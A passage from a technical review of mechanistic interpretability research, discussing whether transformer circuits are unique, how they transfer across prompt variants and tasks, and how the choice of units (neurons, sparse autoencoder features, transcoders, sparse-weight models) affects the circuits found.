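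They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each circuit could be computing. There are several ways to build XOR. One is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), and another is (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

The reverse approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that respond to interventions the way the algorithm's steps would. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

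As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These totals include near-duplicates, because adding a harmless connection to a valid circuit produces another valid circuit. Choosing the sparsest circuit would remove many of them, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not identify a single explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

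Training the networks on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so counts from networks trained on one task may exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

### Attention heads that change roles

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for alternative circuits in four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve the model's prediction of the right text. From the resulting values, they trained the gates in two further ways, with slight pressure to open and with slight pressure to close. This sorts the heads into three kinds:

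- A facilitating head stays open despite the pressure to close.
- An interfering head stays closed despite the pressure to open.
- An irrelevant head follows the pressure in both cases.

The heads' roles varied considerably across ten runs with different random seeds. In the eight-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads facilitated a set of syntax tasks in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap.

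But the selection of heads was far from random. In the syntax tests, about a quarter of the heads in the four models were facilitating. If a random quarter had been facilitating in each run, about 95% of heads would have been facilitating in at least one of ten runs, and almost none in all ten.

Closing the interfering heads raised the probability of the right text, which is evidence from larger models that adding components can make performance worse. But in the eight-billion-parameter model, 59.2% of heads interfered with the syntax tasks in at least one run, and none did so in all ten. Whether a head helps or harms seems to depend on which other heads are active, so researchers cannot make a fixed list of harmful heads to discard. As with accuracy, the training rewards good predictions rather than a close match to the original model, so a set of open heads may do the task differently from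 the full model.

### Testing all subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starts from a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary and whether other neurons could have the same effect. He uses smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, so he can test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

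His first experiment used two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. In 8 of the 10 questions, zeroing separate subsets of the selected neurons each produced at least half the effect of zeroing all 12. By the usual standards, this looks like a real but non-unique circuit for naming capitals.

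However, replacing the same neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The activations are nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 between questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about a particular city. The group therefore appears to matter for the question under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, and the alternative subsets found with zero ablation are not different ways of recalling a capital.

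The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons when the model was asked only for the main character, then copied them into its run on the full question. This shifted the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba", or the equivalent for other questions, in 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, while copying the values of random neurons never did.

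Two separate subsets of neurons were each sufficient to cause the shift in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. "Sufficient" here means that changing the neurons is enough to change the answer, which is a different test from running them alone. Part of the effect was general disruption, because setting the neurons to values from unrelated questions also lowered the margin substantially.

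Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so he treats the result as exploratory. But this pattern is expected if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as they did here. For example, if each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1 and the margin is 3, any four neurons change the answer, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons work in the same way in both cases, but the group seems to have an irreplaceable part only when the margin is larger.

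### The model, the test or the task

Some of the non-uniqueness comes from the tests, including the order in which a search algorithm examines heads. Similarly, the constant neurons in the capitals experiment seem important only under zero ablation. Stricter tests don't remove all the variation, since even the Edge Pruning circuits trained to match the model's full predictions overlapped by as little as 34%. Some of the remaining variation may come from edges the circuits don't need, since Shi and colleagues found removable edges even in the published IOI circuit. Researchers could check this by pruning such edges before comparing circuits.

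More circuits can also perform well when the task is loosely defined. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats the wrong name, so a circuit that only penalises repetition can do well. More varied prompts would exclude it.

Neither point rules out real alternatives inside the model. When contributions to a sum are interchangeable, many subsets of them are sufficient under any reasonable ablation. Calling these subsets rival mechanisms would be misleading, because the model uses all of them at once in an ordinary run. The better explanation is the whole group and how its contributions combine. Evidence for separate mechanisms would be stronger if a second circuit worked without any of the first one's edges. For IOI, the search for a second circuit failed when only three of those edges were excluded. The animacy study described earlier deleted the whole first circuit and found no good replacement.

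Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets researchers predict and control the model. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but give the same predictions. The comparison doesn't quite fit circuits A and B because, as accounts of what the model depends on, they give different predictions about which edges can be cut without changing its answers. Researchers can test these predictions by cutting edges that only one of the circuits contains.

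## Circuits across prompts and tasks

A circuit can also be partial because of the prompts used to find it. A set of prompts defines the task, and the model may not handle all of them in the same way. Suppose the model uses circuit C₁ for half of the prompts and circuit C₂, which shares no components with C₁, for the other half, and scores equally well on both halves.

| Circuit tested | First group | Second group | All prompts |
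|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| C₂ | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| C₁ and C₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The computation is not distributed within either group, and C₁ could be a single attention head. A researcher who found only C₁ would report that it recovers 50%, and might wrongly infer that many small contributions make up the rest. As in the earlier model with two components, average keep and remove fractions would not reveal this mistake, but separate scores for each prompt would.

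The split between groups is easier to miss when they are unequal in size. If 90% of the prompts rely on C₁, C₁ recovers 90% overall. Researchers often accept the smallest circuit that recovers about 80%, so their search could end without finding any of C₂.

### Two tasks in one circuit

A search with a larger size limit may return C₁ and C₂ together, which recover 100% and look like a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests for this by deliberately mixing prompts from two tasks. One is addition. The other is entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box. For example, after reading that box D holds a key and box C a rose, it has to name the contents of box D. The researchers used a gradient-based search method called EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges each time. These are the adjusted recovered fractions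 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity binding circuits are almost useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it still scores 0.92 on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges were therefore probably unnecessary.

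The mixture can be unbalanced. In GPT-2 small, the researchers combined IOI with a task that continues a repeated list of names. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit scored 88% as high on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone. But mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that works for both tasks. With a cruder gradient method, the circuit found on a mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

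Ordinary datasets can mix different kinds of prompt by accident. The three-edge IOI circuit described earlier seemed indispensable only when one circuit had to handle both name orders.

### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

The same researchers made 32 versions of four tasks. For IOI, they added a third name, changed the order of the names, used the passive voice or replaced the names with letters, as in "Person X and Person Y". They searched for a circuit on each version and tested it on comparable versions of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it scored at least as well as the target version's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

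In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits transferred. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. When names were changed to letters, neither circuit transferred in any of the three models tested. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit recovered 56% on letters, compared with 83% for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit recovered 60%, compared with 73% for the name circuit. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.30, where 1 means identical. Searches on two halves of the same version gave an overlap of 0.58, so some of the difference comes from the choice of examples.

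The one-way results are weaker evidence of different mechanisms. In one task, Qwen2.5 had to recall the contents of one of eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. The last-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. The 1.22 counts as a successful transfer because the test only penalises low scores, even though the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole model did.

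In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI prompts in the BABA order matched the model more closely on four of the six other prompt versions than the circuits found on those versions did. A circuit may therefore fail to transfer because the search found a poor circuit at that size, rather than because the model uses a different mechanism.

### Grouping prompts before the search

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, researchers can try to separate the prompts first. The proposed method has four steps:

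1. Estimate how much each edge contributes to the answer on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total.
3. Compress these lists of edges to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

Without using task labels, the grouping step divided a mixture of two to four tasks into single-task groups in each of three models.

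Separating versions of a single task was harder. The researchers had to set the number of groups to the number of versions, because the automatic rule produced too many. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, all the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one version. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different versions in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a boundary between versions in two. For the remaining pairs, grouping by edges did not consistently separate the versions better than random grouping. Most of the differences the method found are obvious from reading the prompts, so it would be more useful if it revealed differences that researchers had not built into the dataset.

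None of this shows that grouping raises faithfulness. The researchers calculated a score that uses the best of the group circuits for each prompt, but only to check that the circuits covered the whole dataset, because having more circuits can raise this score even if the groups are random. There may be little faithfulness to gain. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on an equal mixture of IOI and list continuation scored 0.63 on both tasks, while circuits found on each task separately scored 0.63 and 0.60. The main benefit of grouping would be circuits that are easier to interpret.

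### IOI prompts that should defeat the published algorithm

The IOI algorithm drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests it on prompts where it should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names occur twice. A second version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so the right answer occurs more often than the wrong one.

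GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary", though less strongly. The published circuit preferred it more strongly than the model did:

| Occurrences of Mary and John | Model's logit difference | Published circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 and 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 and 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. The published circuit specifies token positions as well as heads, and the heads that detect repetition receive their input from the second "John". Ordinary prompts repeat only that name. The new prompts also repeat "Mary", but mean ablation removes the signal from that repetition because its position is outside the circuit. The remaining signal causes the S-Inhibition Heads to suppress "John", so the test helps the circuit rule out the wrong answer.

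In the whole model, one S-Inhibition Head gives the second "Mary" and the second "John" about equal attention. When the circuit runs alone, that head gives "John" more than twice as much. Two other S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to "John" even in the whole model, which may be why the model still tends to get the answer right.

The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, but needed 10 more edges when "Mary" occurred twice and 20 more when it occurred three times. These edges carry the signal that "Mary" is repeated. Adding them lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.62 for two occurrences (77% of the model's) and 0.97 for three (79%), so the new circuits perform worse than the published one but describe the model better.

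The published list of heads therefore holds up better than the three-step algorithm. It remains unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and one Previous Token Head attends mainly to whichever name came first, but Nainani and colleagues leave a detailed study to future work. In all of their examples, the wrong answer is also the last name mentioned, so the model could be answering correctly on all three kinds of prompt by avoiding the most recent name.

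The 2026 study of task versions included prompts of the same form, with "Mary was talking on the phone" as the extra clause. When the researchers measured each edge's effect in GPT-2 small directly, the ordinary IOI circuit recovered 95% on these prompts, and the circuit found on them recovered 92%. On ordinary prompts, both circuits recovered 94%. This supports the finding that the model reuses most of its mechanism. The ordinary circuit also no longer outperformed the model, as one would expect if the earlier excess came from fixing the token positions. The results were less consistent with EAP-IG, where the circuit found on the new prompts recovered only 55% on ordinary ones, compared with 73% for the ordinary circuit.

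### Which components recur within a task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further tests. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts matter on every prompt, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They tested both properties on five models with two to four billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard.

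For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. The task circuit S consists of the units selected on at least half of the prompts. If Cᵢ is the set for prompt i, then

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Li and Subramani ran this procedure once with heads and MLP blocks as units and once with individual MLP neurons. They used two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculates gradients differently.

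| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when the other tasks' circuits are removed. The larger units recur consistently but are barely specific to a task, while neurons are fairly specific but rarely recur. This contrast depends partly on what counts as a unit.

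In Gemma 2 2B, part of the result for larger units follows from the circuit size, because each prompt's circuit has 24 units and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, most of the units selected on any task were MLP blocks, and on addition the average was 23.7 of the 24. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so they would look consistent and unspecific whatever the tasks were. This does not explain the results for the Llama and Qwen models, where attention heads made up half to three quarters of each task circuit and the specificity gaps were also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

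The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A component's absence from a circuit may therefore reflect the search method as much as the model.

### Necessary for one task or for every task

Removing many parts of a model usually harms it, whatever those parts do. To allow for this, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, containing the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks:

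necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For heads and MLP blocks, the average was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. The random set cannot always match the circuit exactly. If a circuit contains nearly all of Gemma's MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to build the random set. Using attention heads instead would make the comparison less demanding, because losing a few heads usually does less harm than losing whole MLP blocks.

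Even a perfect random control can't show that a component is specific to one task. Suppose component g prepares every token for later layers, a is needed only for addition, and b only for IOI. Addition fails completely without g or a, and IOI fails completely without g or b.

| Components removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| g and a (the addition circuit) | 0% | 0% |
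| g and b (the IOI circuit) | 0% | 0% |
| g | 0% | 0% |
| a | 0% | 100% |
| Random set of the same size | 100% | 100% |

The circuit {g, b} passes a necessity test for addition, even when compared with random components, although b contributes nothing to addition. Researchers need the other task as a control to detect this. The specificity gap between the two full circuits is zero, even though a is perfectly specific to addition. To identify a, researchers have to remove the shared and unshared parts of the circuits separately.

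Li and Subramani also tested this by separately removing, for each pair of tasks, the components that the two circuits shared and those that belonged to only one. On every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to one circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. For addition, however, removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks, so the addition circuit contained a set of components specific to addition even though the circuit as a whole was not.

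The results also depend on whether prompts are examined individually. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the IOI experiment with learned features, which are patterns of activation that a separate network extracts from the model. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing the most important features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, damage that a test of only the shared features would have missed. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. However, the second removal involved at least four times as many features, so some of the additional damage may come from removing more of them.

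### Should an explanation include general-purpose components?

A component can be part of a task's mechanism even if other tasks also use it. Li and Subramani acknowledge that models may develop general operations, such as retrieving information from earlier in the text, and combine them in different ways. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who found that a task about coloured objects reused 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani reply that overlap alone cannot establish a shared algorithm, because they also found overlap between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions.

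Whether a shared component belongs in the explanation depends on what the component does. Induction heads help with many kinds of repeated text, but an explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" needs to include them because they carry information about which name is repeated. An MLP block that prepares every token for later layers is also necessary for the answer, but it may do nothing to favour "Mary" over "John". An explanation of the choice between the names can treat that block as background, although an explanation of how the model produces any sensible answer should include it.

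Zero ablation cannot separate these two roles because it removes everything a component contributes. Li and Subramani obtained similar results with mean ablation, but mean-ablating many MLP blocks at once can also disrupt general processing. Resample ablation with a closely matched prompt would be a more precise test because it would preserve most general information.

All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose functions the study did not analyse. Of the three attention heads, one attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the words relevant to each task. Those two heads may do general work that a good explanation of each task should describe, but their attention patterns alone do not show what information they pass on.

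## Heads, neurons, features and weights as units of a circuit

A computation can look distributed because researchers have divided the model into unsuitable units. Li and Subramani's results, for instance, depended on whether they counted neurons or larger units. Researchers therefore have to check whether a circuit made of other units would have fewer of them before concluding that a transformer spreads a task over many components.

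### One direction in two neurons

Suppose two neurons have activations n₁ and n₂. Both are 1 when the text is about a city and 0 otherwise, and a later component adds them together to get a logit of 2 or 0. In terms of neurons, the computation is distributed, since each supplies half the logit. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (n₁ + n₂)/√2

v = (n₁ − n₂)/√2

The activations (1, 1) become (√2, 0). Only u changes, so ablating u removes the whole effect and ablating v does nothing. The circuit now has one unit instead of two, although the model is the same.

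However, this method easily produces a short description. If a later component reads a weighted sum of the neurons, an axis along those weights carries the entire effect, whatever the neurons do individually. In the earlier example of divisibility by 6, suppose n₁ is 1 for even numbers and n₂ is 1 for multiples of 3. The output again depends only on n₁ + n₂, so u carries the entire effect. But the model has run two separate tests, and a researcher who described u as a single "divisible by 6" unit would miss them. Testing the number 4 would reveal the mistake, because it activates only n₁. If every prompt used a number that passed both tests or neither, this case would look exactly like the city example.

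A simpler replacement for part of a model can match that part's outputs and still compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting a list, where many algorithms give the same result.

### Learned features and the error term

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, search for better axes automatically. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

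h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and z is how active that feature is. Most z values are zero. The error term e is the part of h that the features do not reconstruct.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits with such features as nodes and called them sparse feature circuits. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, these circuits also include error terms as nodes. An error node counts as one unit, but it is a vector with as many numbers as the activation it came from, and it has no description.

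Removing the error terms also removes their contribution to the score. Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 3, of which the features supply 2.4 and the error term 0.6. A circuit of ten features that supply 1.8 recovers 80% with the error node and 60% without it. Without the error node, even a circuit containing every feature recovers only 80%. If the error term opposed the right answer, removing it would raise the score instead. With SAEs at several layers, inaccuracies can build up, because each layer then starts from an input that is already slightly wrong.

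The error term also complicates experiments that edit a feature. If researchers change z and put the rebuilt vector back into the model, they delete e at the same time, so the measured effect mixes the two changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a simple correction, which is to add only the change in the features to the original activation:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D is the whole dictionary of directions.

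A small error doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a model whose units they knew. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at any token. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They gave the SAE a dictionary of the right size and the right number of active features.

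The SAE's normalised squared error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest learned direction was 0.465, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the output from itself, reached a similarity of 0.709 with an error of about 0.01. Both methods gave compact descriptions that reproduced the layer's output well, but neither fully recovered the units the layer was using.

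An SAE's design also affects how many true features it recovers. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, an SAE with 20 active features recovered 98.4% of the true features, while one with 50 recovered 23.4%.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built on transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs and applied them to an 18-layer language model. An attribution graph describes how the model reached its answer on a single prompt. Researchers build one as follows:

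1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they take there.
3. They add an error node wherever the transcoder fails to match an MLP output. On this prompt, the resulting replacement model then gives the same answer as the original.
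4. They calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on later features and on the logits.

Freezing makes the last step possible. According to the summary *Paper of the Day*, freezing makes all interactions between features linear, so their effects add up.

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total path strength from the input tokens to the output that runs through features alone. If the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It is more lenient because it gives partial credit for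 nodes whose input is only partly explained.

Anthropic's completeness score gives "complete" a third meaning. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the model, and later work used the word for necessity. A graph could score perfectly on Anthropic's measure and be incomplete in both other senses, because a backup that was inactive on the original run had no effect to include in the graph.

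Frozen attention is another limitation. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend. A graph with frozen attention can show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Knowledge Atlas, a site that summarises research, lists this gap among the method's limits, along with the difficulty of interpreting features that prevent an output. It reports that the method gives satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, so published examples probably overstate how often it works. Anthropic's announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

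Researchers check a graph by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The open-source version of the method, *circuit-tracer*, which is available on PyPI, has this check built in. A successful check is evidence that the feature can affect the answer, but Lamsiyah and colleagues note that explaining how the model reaches its answer when nothing is changed takes further evidence. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia has published.

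The transcoder can also give the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits with the same behaviour. In a language model, the equivalent would be a graph that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" when the model had computed "Texas" as an intermediate step. Such a graph could have few error nodes and good scores, because both scores measure how well the features stand in for the MLP blocks on one prompt.

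### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons are nevertheless as small as those built from features. Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP block, where a final matrix multiplication has already mixed the neurons together. Their comparison used the neurons' activations before that multiplication. These are arguably more natural units because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

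One test of Llama 3.1 8B used subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though those coordinates are weighted sums of the same activations. This is the rotation example at a larger scale, in a real model.

Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when found with a standard gradient method. RelP closed this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also eliminated almost all of the score. RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation when calculating gradients, much as an attribution graph does, but Arora and colleagues ran the final ablations on the original model. They also let the SAE circuits include error terms, which neuron circuits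 do not need.

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the nodes were all MLP neurons and the attention heads kept running. In a separate test that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The same behaviour therefore looks much more compact when measured in neurons than in connections.

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and these neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found using transcoder features in a different model. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the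 model named the capitals of other states instead. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer.

Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. The model must therefore have information about the state available, which is evidence against a direct step from city to capital. Finding the same steps with two kinds of units is also some evidence that the steps are in the models themselves. This second piece of evidence would be stronger if Arora and colleagues had not chosen the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups the earlier study had found.

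### Transformers with few connections

Another option is to train a model whose units are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and lowered the number kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

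They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Each node in their circuits is a unit such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and each edge is a single weight. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps or removes each node, penalising both wrong predictions and large circuits. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over the training data and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss.

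At any given loss, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits are therefore sufficient to reach the chosen loss and necessary in the loose sense.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

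1. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either type.
2. Another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues used the circuit for nested lists to predict an error that the full model should make on new inputs. The circuit selects one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. A long list should dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, so the circuit explains some of its behavior beyond the prompts used to find the circuit.

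Even this model contained redundancy. In the nested-list circuit, a later attention layer wrote almost the same signal to the same place as an earlier one. Deleting the later signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a scaled copy of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues concluded that the later signal was redundant, left it out of the circuit and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. The resulting circuit is easier to read but might fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because part of the later layer repeats the calculation independently.

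*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports a replication of the main results and evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". The pruning method gives some reason to expect this, because it rewards circuits for right answers, not for matching the model. It could therefore find a circuit that does the task differently from the model, as may have happened with the three-edge IOI circuit. Gao and colleagues also rescale each pruned circuit's logits to improve its predictions, and they are unsure whether this is justified in general. In early tests, they found it much harder to maintain performance when they replaced the removed nodes with values from random training text instead of averages.

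Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

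### Transformers with few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their model needed MLP blocks eight times as wide as a dense model's to reach the same loss, but its neurons were much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, compared with 50% for guessing.

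They then looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping only 11 neurons and setting all others to zero preserves just over 95% of that probability. Setting only those 11 to zero leaves about 20% of it, while removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect. They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. Of the 16 prompts, 15 reached 95% with 50 neurons or fewer, and the median circuit had 12.

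| Predicted word | Model's probability | Neurons in circuit | Share kept by circuit alone | Share left without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cry | 83.8% | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| eat | 98.3% | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| treasure | 91.7% | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

Three neurons are nearly sufficient for "mirror" but barely necessary. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant pathways. If they are right, a model can have several pathways to the same word even when its neurons are forced to specialise.

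The probabilities exaggerate the contrast, however. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), removing the "mirror" circuit lowers the word from 6.9 to 2.2, a loss of 4.7 nats. Removing the "eat" circuit lowers that word from 4.1 to −1.4, a loss of 5.5 nats. The losses are similar, but "mirror" remains very likely because it started at 99.9%. Removing a 20-neuron circuit still leaves "mirror" with a probability of about 62%, so other neurons must support it. They could be backups, or they could each add a little to the total.

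### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

The units that work in sparse models don't carry over directly to dense ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took the smallest possible unit, a single weight, and asked whether a short description can predict when it matters. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule that picks out such tokens. They then tested each rule in two ways:

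recovery = share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where the rule applies

inverse = share undone by restoring it only where the rule does not apply

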